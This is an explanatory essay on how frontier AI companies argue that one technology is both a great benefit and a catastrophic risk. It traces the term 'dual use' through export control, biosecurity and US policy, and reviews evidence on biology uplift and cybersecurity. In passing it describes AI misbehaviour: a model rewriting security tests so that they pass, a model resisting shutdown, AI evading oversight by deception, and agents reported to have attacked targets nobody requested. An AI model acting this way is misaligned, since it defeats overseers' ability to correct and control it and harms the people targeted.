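# The Dual-Use Argument for Frontier AI: How Companies Present One Technology as Both a Great Benefit and a Catastrophic Risk

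## What dual use means and who the frontier AI companies are

Frontier AI is the common name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and for the companies that build them. A model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. Frontier models write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields of knowledge, and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that build them describe them as capable of both great good and great harm. "Dual use" is the usual term for such a technology. The term is decades older than these models and has two meanings that people often confuse. It can describe a technology that both civilians and armies can use, or one that can both help and do serious harm.

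Five companies come up throughout the debate. OpenAI, which started in San Francisco in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is Google's AI laboratory, formed in 2023 when the London company DeepMind merged with a research group inside Google. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for its Llama models, whose weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the finished model) anyone could download. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok and now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. This list can change, because a model no longer counts as frontier once enough better ones appear, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek compete with all five.

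### The military sense

The older meaning of dual use comes from export control. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on sales to the Soviet bloc through a body called COCOM. By 1993 its East-West focus was outdated, and the 17 member states agreed to close it, according to the official history of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia, Poland and Hungary joined the talks on the new arrangement in 1995, and it began work in 1996 with 33 founding states. It aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms. Its members keep common lists of weapons and of sensitive dual-use goods and technologies, which each government applies through its own licensing system.

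*Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) has the clearest legal definition of dual use. An item is dual-use if it has both civil and military uses. Items include software and technology, and the definition expressly covers anything that could help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters need a licence for every item listed in a long annex. A catch-all clause also requires a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told the exporter that it may end up in a weapons-of-mass-destruction programme, or in military equipment in a country under an arms embargo.

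Much therefore depends on who is buying. This framework does not treat military use as wrongdoing, and a company that sells lasers to an allied army is doing ordinary, licensed business. One article of the European Union regulation is an exception. It covers surveillance tools that a buyer may use for "internal repression", a harm that police can do without an army. So even within export law, the first meaning of dual use had begun to shift toward the second.

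AI models fit export control lists badly. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found no widely accepted multilateral framework that explicitly classed advanced AI as dual use. It also noted that the Wassenaar lists and the EU regulation both exclude software that is generally available to the public. According to the brief, the deeper problem is that export frameworks depend on identifying specific uses of a technology, and nobody can list those for a general-purpose model.

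### The benefit and harm sense

The second meaning comes from biology. In 2001, Australian scientists engineered a strain of the mousepox virus that killed all the mice without immunity, all the vaccinated mice, and 60 percent of the mice with genetic resistance. The work might have helped to control rodent plagues. But mousepox is related to smallpox, and *Dual-use decision making* notes that the research left open the possibility that someone could modify a human poxvirus in the same way. Later that year, an attacker mailed anthrax to American senators and media figures. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five died.

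The main American response was the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee acknowledged the arms-control meaning of dual use, but focused on what it called the "dual use dilemma", that the techniques biologists use to improve human health can also be used to make biological weapons. For example, many of the methods for weakening a live virus to make a vaccine also have offensive applications. The committee thought it futile to lock up dangerous pathogens and know-how the way governments lock up fissile material, because the knowledge and equipment had already spread around the world. It proposed reviewing experiments in advance instead. According to the National Research Council's summary of the plan, biosafety committees that already existed at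 some 400 American institutions would have to approve seven types of "experiments of concern", including making an infectious agent more lethal and making vaccines useless.

This changed what was being controlled. An export officer decides whether a thing may cross a border, whereas the Fink committee was asking whether a scientist should do a particular experiment at all. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology policy, treats the committee's report as the point where official concern moved from technologies to research.

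The new category was very wide. The 2004 charter of the US government's advisory board on biosecurity, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, included any biological research with a legitimate scientific purpose "that may be misused" to threaten public health or national security. The board later defined a smaller class, "dual-use research of concern". It covers research that experts can reasonably anticipate will produce results that someone "could directly" misapply, creating a significant threat with broad consequences; *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* gives the full wording. Even this narrower definition may not have helped. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) judged that the label had failed in its only purpose, to show clearly which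 research needs extra scrutiny.

The two meanings overlap but are not the same. A military use of biology can be beneficial, as when an army develops a vaccine for its soldiers, and a civilian use can be harmful, as when a sect produces a pathogen. Bioethicists therefore tend to define misuse without reference to armies. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* defines it as any unethical or malicious application, civilian or military.

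### Why a kitchen knife is not dual use

*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* presents a definition by the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid as the typical one. They write that the dual-use dilemma arises because "one and the same piece of scientific research" sometimes has the potential for bad as well as good uses. That condition alone would also cover ordinary tools such as kitchen knives, so the definition needs a further condition to exclude them.

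Dual-use technologies differ from ordinary tools mainly in the scale of harm they make possible. A person with a knife can kill a few people before others step in. By contrast, a 2005 study calculated that four grams of botulinum toxin, released at a single dairy plant, could kill 400,000 people. *One Study, Two Paths* counts that study among the most contentious papers in the field.

Requiring misuse to be foreseeable doesn't exclude knives, since stabbings are easy to foresee, but it helps exclude the basic discoveries that later weapons depend on. The structure of DNA, for example, underlies all of genetic engineering, yet no one would call it research of concern. Foreseeability is harder to judge. The physicist Leó Szilárd saw early that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to a bomb, and discussed with colleagues whether to keep results secret. Most cases are less clear, and predicting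 how a given finding will be misused takes, according to *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, "extraordinary insight into the minds and plans of nefarious actors". In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2010), John Forge suggested a more practical test, which asks whether people actually have the capacity and willingness to put an item to bad ends, not just whether they could. On that view, an item can become dual-use without itself changing, as fertiliser does once bomb-makers start buying it.

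The remaining question is whether dual use requires intent to harm. Miller and Selgelid trace the dilemma to "the potential actions of others", such as a thief who steals a dangerous agent. The original researcher means well; the botulinum study, for example, was meant to show how to protect the milk supply. If dual use requires a second person with bad intentions, then an accidental laboratory leak is a different kind of problem, however many people it kills. Biologists have not applied this distinction very strictly. Imperiale and Casadevall observed that over a decade the dual-use debate had largely moved from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate attack, to biosafety, which concerns accidents. The question is sharper for AI, because one of the harms people fear from it involves no ill-meaning person.

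### The term in American AI law

President Joe Biden brought the phrase into AI policy with Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" by several criteria together. The model has broad training data. Its training generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it is applicable across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it performs at a high level, or "could be easily modified" to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order lists three examples of such risk:

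- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- evading human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

None of the criteria depends on whether armies use the model, so "dual use" here has the biologists' meaning, although export lawyers had made the term familiar. The third example goes further than the biologists did, because a model that escapes oversight by deceiving people can do harm without a malicious user.

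The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies whose models met the definition to disclose their training plans, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Officials had no agreed way to measure "serious risk", so the order temporarily applied these duties to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the main threshold. The model thresholds measure the amount of computation used in training, which is at best an indirect sign of what a model can do. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, was also imprecise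 in a report that used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while conceding that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities. European legislators did not adopt the term in their own AI Act.

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The nearest thing to a successor is the "covered frontier model", a category Trump created in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the head of the National Security Agency to set the threshold using classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". Biological weapons and evasion of human control are not among the criteria.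 The order invites developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Although the order does not use the phrase "dual use", analysts at the Congressional Research Service read it as treating advanced AI as a potential dual-use tool, comparable to the sensors, lasers and avionics on the Wassenaar list. That reading is close to the term's original military sense.

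In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Existing legal definitions did not change for the time being, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. In early December some agencies were still writing "AI", Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

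### Capability, use, safeguard and intention

Much of the argument about frontier AI goes wrong because people confuse four things, which a simple example can separate. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can examine the code of a hospital's booking system and find the mistake that would give a stranger access.

That skill is a capability, meaning something the model is able to do, and a use is what people do with it. The hospital's engineers can use the skill to find the mistake and repair it, and an extortionist can use it to break in. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse to find vulnerabilities and distribute patches, and it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. How far the helpful and harmful uses draw on the same capability, in this field and in biology, is an empirical question.

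A safeguard limits harmful use but leaves the capability in place. A company might train the model to refuse suspicious requests, filter its answers, or check who a customer is before allowing security work. Someone who gets around the refusal, or steals the weights and retrains the model, still gets the capability. Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use model therefore included models provided to users with technical safeguards against their unsafe capabilities. When a company says "our model won't do that," it is describing a safeguard, and the model may still have the dangerous capability.

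Intentions belong to people and are mostly invisible. The engineer and the extortionist may type the same request, word for word. Safeguards have to rely on indirect signs, such as the customer's identity, the target, or the pattern of earlier requests, so they tend to hinder some honest users and let some dishonest ones through. The developer's good intentions, like those behind the botulinum research, do very little to determine how other people use the technology.

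Three further terms describe how harm comes about. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as the extortionist does. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, the engineers might ask the model to make the booking system pass its security tests, and the model might rewrite the tests, which nobody wanted even though the request wasn't malicious. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop, for example if the model used its skill on the computers it runs on and kept going after staff tried to shut it down. Misalignment can be trivial, and a person usually notices and corrects it, but correction no longer works once control is lost. Some executives at the companies take that possibility seriously. In a recent essay that Giella quotes, Alexandr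 Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over AI systems that improve themselves without any constraint.

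## The three claims and the premises that link them to building AI

Frontier AI companies have explained why they build a technology that they describe as dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the most concise explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that AI would capture "the incredible power of cognition" and so could bring about "great good *and* great ill", much like the human mind. That sentence contains three claims: AI is extremely powerful (the power claim), it can do great good (the benefit claim), and it can do great harm (the harm claim). OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the same claims with different emphasis. Some well-known researchers reject one of them.

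### The power claim

Anthropic bases the power claim mostly on a trend. In 2019, several of its future founders worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) extended the trend and concluded that AI's impact might compare with that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade. The company tended to think this more likely than not. It admitted that almost everyone who had made such a claim about their own project had been wrong, "often laughably so", and that its own work might have biased it.

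Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, defines "powerful AI" more precisely as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which is why Amodei called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". At the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that such models would arrive within two to four years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

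OpenAI prefers the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its 2018 charter defines AGI by economic performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and calls the timeline uncertain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that people will do things with AI that "dwarf" what they could do with steam engines or electricity.

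Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University and the best-known critics of the power claim, would accept part of that comparison. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI may well prove as transformative as electricity or the internet. But electricity took decades to change factories, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products by people and institutions. They argue that adoption is slow and that better methods do little to speed it up, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes can cause serious harm. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system can affect the world only as far as people give it access and authority, and that people can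 withhold both. If they are right, the large effects of AI, good and bad, will spread over decades, and institutions will have time to respond as they did to earlier technologies.

Amodei had answered a similar view in 2024. He accepted that intelligence runs into limits: experiments on cells take a fixed time, some data does not exist, some systems are chaotic, laws and habits change slowly, and physical laws do not change. But he thought that many delays in science come from a lack of insight. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guessed that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast, and that intelligence would over time make it possible to get around the other limits too. Both sides therefore agree that there are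 bottlenecks but disagree about how quickly they will be overcome.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That counts against any version of the objection that relied on models improving slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about adoption, and Amodei has conceded part of it. In the January essay, he called slow diffusion "definitely real" and said it was why he expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs over one to five years rather than sooner.

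Slow adoption may also delay the benefits more than the harms. A hospital needs approval before it lets a model treat patients, but an extortionist can use one to break into computer systems without it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too. That is true, but the defenders have to adopt it first.

### The benefit claim

The companies name similar benefits but rank them differently. Amodei's 2024 essay has five headings: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Health comes first and gets the most specific predictions. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He also gave a personal reason for urgency, which is that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

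Anthropic's 2023 statement, by contrast, has very little about benefits. Amodei later explained that he thought talking about risk would achieve more, because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions could greatly change the likelihood of the risks. He also worried that a company praising its own technology would sound like a propagandist.

For OpenAI, access is a large part of the benefit. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published by OpenAI in February 2023, mentions abundance, a faster-growing economy and new scientific knowledge, and describes a world where everyone can get help "with almost any cognitive task". Three years later, Altman described the goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Anthropic's most vivid examples are cures, which can help patients who never use a frontier model. When the benefit is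 that everyone has the model, it is harder to separate from the risk that some people will misuse it.

Google DeepMind can point to a scientific benefit that already exists. Its AlphaFold system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. One of them, chief executive Demis Hassabis, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end disease, perhaps within a decade or so.

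### The harm claim

In 2023 Anthropic gave two reasons to expect serious harm. The first was that developers might fail to control systems more capable than themselves, much as a chess novice has great difficulty spotting a grandmaster's bad moves. The second was that rapid progress might disrupt jobs and the balance of power so badly that companies or countries would race to use systems they could not trust.

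Amodei's January 2026 essay lists five categories of risk, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. They are the AI's own goals ("autonomy risks"), misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of rapid change. The September essay's shorter list includes loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Both lists include harms that don't require a malicious user.

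OpenAI's list of risks has changed more. The 2018 charter mentioned uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and a race that left no time for safety. In 2023 the company warned of misuse, "drastic accidents" and social disruption. It said it would operate as if the risks were existential, though some people in the field thought them fictitious. Altman's 2026 principles name more specific dangers, including models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, and control of superintelligence by a handful of companies. They mention catastrophic harm and the need for alignment work, but not extinction. Fortune (2026) found a similar change in OpenAI's tax filings. The company changed its mission statement six times in nine filings and dropped the last references to safety in the 2025 form, although it still mentions safety when describing its mission online.

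Google DeepMind's version resembles Anthropic's. In the *60 Minutes* interview, Hassabis worried that malicious people would repurpose AI systems and that people might lose control of the systems as they became more autonomous. In a technical paper the same month, DeepMind sorted the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (those that arise from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault). Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

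The companies mostly avoid saying in writing how likely any of this is. Amodei publicly put a number on the power claim, but wrote in January 2026 that he did not mean his essay to communicate "certainty or even likelihood" about the dangers. Estimates do come up in interviews. In 2023 a commenter on an internet forum credited him with an estimate of around 25 percent for the chance that the technology could end human civilisation. Someone who read only the essays would have trouble telling whether a company meant one chance in four or one in a thousand, and those two probabilities would justify very different policies.

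Yann LeCun is the most prominent critic of the harm claim. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. LeCun expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually and thinks this will be good for people, so he accepts the power and benefit claims, at least in the long run. But in October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that fears of AI becoming a threat to humanity were "complete B.S."

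One of LeCun's arguments is that language models lack abilities such as understanding the physical world and planning. That argument has weakened as models have improved. Amodei's September essay describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. LeCun also argues that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and that engineers will decide a system's goals. This argument does not depend on models being weak. Amodei also thinks that engineers' choices matter a great deal, but he is much less sure that they will choose well.

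### Why the three claims do not settle what to do

OpenAI's 2023 statement concluded that because "the upside of AGI is so great," it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop development forever. The upside explains why stopping would be undesirable, but it makes stopping impossible only if people who want the upside will carry on whatever anyone else decides. The statement rules out only a permanent stop, so a ten-year halt would be consistent with it. OpenAI proposed releasing steadily more powerful systems so that society could adapt to each, and changing that plan if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. Altman now expects periods when companies and governments will have to solve serious safety problems together "before proceeding further".

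Anthropic's conclusion in 2023 depended on how hard safety turned out to be. In its optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic concluded that "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". The company added that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed.

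Whether to build AI, wait, or not build it at all depends on premises that the three claims do not contain. All three claims are true in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, where AI is just as powerful as before and could in principle do great good, but could also do great harm, and the company concludes that nobody should build it. The claims are equally consistent with waiting. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* wrote that the upside "isn't going anywhere, it's still there in 20 years." Someone who accepts the claims but thinks the harm is unlikely, or easy to prevent, can reasonably favor building it.

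The post asked companies to publish those premises and the observations that would make them stop. Possible premises it listed were that a less careful company or another country might build the technology first, or that researchers need large models to learn how to control larger ones. Anthropic has since answered part of this request. In November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He gave no test for this, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would make Anthropic stop.

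Harlan Stewart, a critic whom thezvi quotes, accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that people should act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had sufficient evidence that they were not. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "much more significant action" would have to wait for stronger evidence of imminent danger. The comparison is not quite fair, since the 2023 passage was about what to assume and the 2026 passage was about when governments should impose drastic rules. Still, the two passages are in tension, and by September Amodei had changed his position again and wanted the industry to slow down.

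### The full argument

A company needs five premises to link the three claims to a decision to build AI. None of the companies sets them out together, but their statements include or imply all five.

1. **Power:** AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
2. **Benefit:** AI can do great good.
3. **Harm:** AI can do great harm.
4. **Sameness:** Nobody can obtain the benefits without also creating the dangerous capability.
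5. **Steerability:** Developers' choices largely determine the size of the risk.
6. **Net value:** If developers choose well, the benefits justify the risk that remains.
7. **Others will build:** If this developer abstains, others will create the technology anyway.
8. **Better hands:** Total risk is lower with this developer at the frontier than without it.
9. **Conclusion:** This developer should build frontier AI, and do so carefully.

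The companies rarely say outright that the same capabilities produce both the benefits and the dangers. Amodei comes closest when he compares AI to the human mind, which nobody could make good at medicine and incapable of crime. He has sounded more hopeful about separating out particular dangers. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he spoke of removing a "very narrow range of dangerous tasks" from a model without making it less viable as a product. But much of what he then described was a model clever enough to see through a would-be bioterrorist's cover story and refuse, which is a safeguard and doesn't remove the capability.

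Of the premises, Amodei argues most directly for steerability. He rejects the picture of AI development as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

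The claim of net value depends on that belief, because it weighs the benefits against the risk that remains. OpenAI asserts net value more plainly, as when Altman writes that AI will be "hugely beneficial on the whole". Neither he nor Amodei sets out a calculation.

Amodei gave his fullest statement of the premise that others will build AI near the end of the January 2026 essay. He wrote that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries would continue.

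The better-hands argument differs by company. Amodei says that Anthropic can reduce risk across the industry by setting an example that rivals come under pressure to follow, which he calls a "race to the top". In 2023 Anthropic also argued that safety researchers need access to frontier models, because some dangers might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. OpenAI said in its charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would be insufficient. But it also promised to stop competing and help if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. Anyone who uses the better-hands argument to justify building AI should presumably accept some promise of this kind, since the justification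 disappears once an equally responsible developer is about to succeed.

The dual-use argument combines two arguments that share some premises. The first is that AI is worth building because its benefits exceed the remaining risk, which would be true even if nobody else wanted to build it. The second is that AI is coming anyway, and this developer will make it less dangerous. A company could make the second argument while wishing that the technology did not exist. The forum post asked for a statement of that kind, including the words "We wish we didn't have to do this", but one commenter doubted that the companies felt that way.

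The two arguments are also in tension. If others will build AI regardless, most of the benefits will probably arrive regardless too, so no single developer can count them as a reason for taking part. It can count only the difference its own participation makes, mainly to risk. Amodei accepted something like this in 2024, when he called the development of AI and many of its benefits seemingly inevitable. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The benefits are lost if everyone abstains, and the authoritarian powers gain if only the democracies do.

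### The same argument about other technologies

The form of the argument is not specific to AI, so substituting another technology is one way to see which premises matter.

Nuclear power fits quite well. It is powerful, it produces electricity without burning anything, and a bad accident can make a region uninhabitable. Sameness holds in part, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Steerability is strong, because reactor design, containment and inspection greatly affect the danger. Governments have mostly disagreed about net value. France gets around two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last three in April 2023. Amodei lists nuclear power among the advances that regulation or "misplaced fears" have held back. Hardly anyone defends a reactor by arguing that a neighbouring country will build one anyway. Each country gets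 the electricity from its own reactors, and abstaining does not make a neighbour's reactor more dangerous.

Nuclear weapons are the opposite case. The benefit governments claim for them is deterrence, which consists of the ability to do the harm, so "sameness" is true almost by definition. Very few people would say that the bomb was worth inventing if nobody else could have made one. The case for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, rested on "others will build" and "better hands". In 1939 Leó Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards such a weapon. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had no significant bomb programme, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and the project continued without the rival that had prompted it.

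The case for making a new vaccine needs much less of this argument. A vaccine can save many lives, but it can also injure people. In 1955, an American manufacturer sold polio vaccine that contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. A manufacturing failure caused the harm, so steerability clearly holds, and regulators tightened their rules afterwards. The manufacturer still has to demonstrate net value in clinical trials before it can sell a vaccine. A regulator would not approve one because a rival company was about to sell something worse.

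The companies' case for AI is partly like the case for a vaccine and partly like the case for building the bomb, and a critic has to answer both arguments. Altman's claim that AI will do far more good than harm needs evidence comparable to a vaccine's trial results. Amodei's claim that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" depends instead on how close the rivals are and whether they would agree to stop.

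## Whether benefit and harm come from the same capability

The sameness premise is that nobody can get the benefits of AI without also creating the dangerous capability. If this is false, a company could build the useful capability without the dangerous one and would have much less to justify. Biology, computer security and cryptography offer the most evidence, which supports the premise more strongly in security and cryptography than in biology.

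### Biology

The best-known demonstration predates ChatGPT. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described an experiment with their company's drug-design software. The software proposed new molecules, predicted how each would act in the body, and lowered the score of any it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on the misuse of new science, they changed the software to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that scored above their cut-off. These included the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data.

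In this case, the benefit and the harm come from almost exactly the same capability, because software has to identify poisons in order to avoid them. But the experiment covered only design, and nobody made any of the molecules. A chemical weapon also takes ingredients, equipment and skill, which the software did not supply.

The worry is that language models could supply some of the skill. Researchers measure this in trials of uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with other available tools. A typical trial gives some participants a model and the others only the internet.

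*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, alongside the internet. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

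Four people with AI and five without it completed the three central tasks. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and some of the other results do favour AI. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

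Growing cells and cloning DNA are also routine work for biology students. If AI made the participants better at growing cells, the same improvement would be uplift for a would-be attacker and education for anyone else, so the trial could not measure the two separately.

The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which 57 novices worked through eight sets of problems, some on dangerous viruses and others on general laboratory biology. They were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone, according to a comparison of such trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The comparison also lists a controlled trial by Anthropic in 2025, which found uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4.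 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of study, but the difference in methods probably doesn't explain the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the laboratory trial's authors noted in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Yet a few months later, models of that generation helped novices in the laboratory only a little, if at all.

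These models are now more than a year old. The American company Reflection ran a newer but much smaller trial before releasing its model Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, half of them with Beam and half with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The trial was too small to show much either way, and it tested only whether Beam was more helpful than a model people could already use. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each can find no added risk while the total risk keeps rising.

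Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more and comes first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly distinguishes a lone amateur, who still lacks the manual skill, from an organised group, which can combine a model's advice with its own people and equipment. A state programme would gain less in proportion, but even a small improvement could matter more because the programme is already so capable.

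Experts are also the people AI can help most in legitimate research, for much the same reason. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes to a standard cloning procedure that made it 79 times as efficient in tests with the start-up Red Queen Bio. The novices in the 2025 trial had struggled with cloning, but scientists could test GPT-5's suggestions and keep the ones that worked. An expert with bad intentions could do the same. So far, benefit has exceeded harm in biology mainly because few people who want to cause mass death have laboratory skills and access to a laboratory. That protection does not come from the models, and it will weaken if automated laboratories start doing the manual work.

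### Cybersecurity

Cyberattackers can do all their work on a computer, without a laboratory. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could search important software for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within weeks. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10000 critical software flaws*.

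Finding the flaws turned out to be easier than fixing them, and Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", noted that almost none of the flaws had a patch yet, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details others would need to check its figures. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about that, attackers using other models may not have been far behind.

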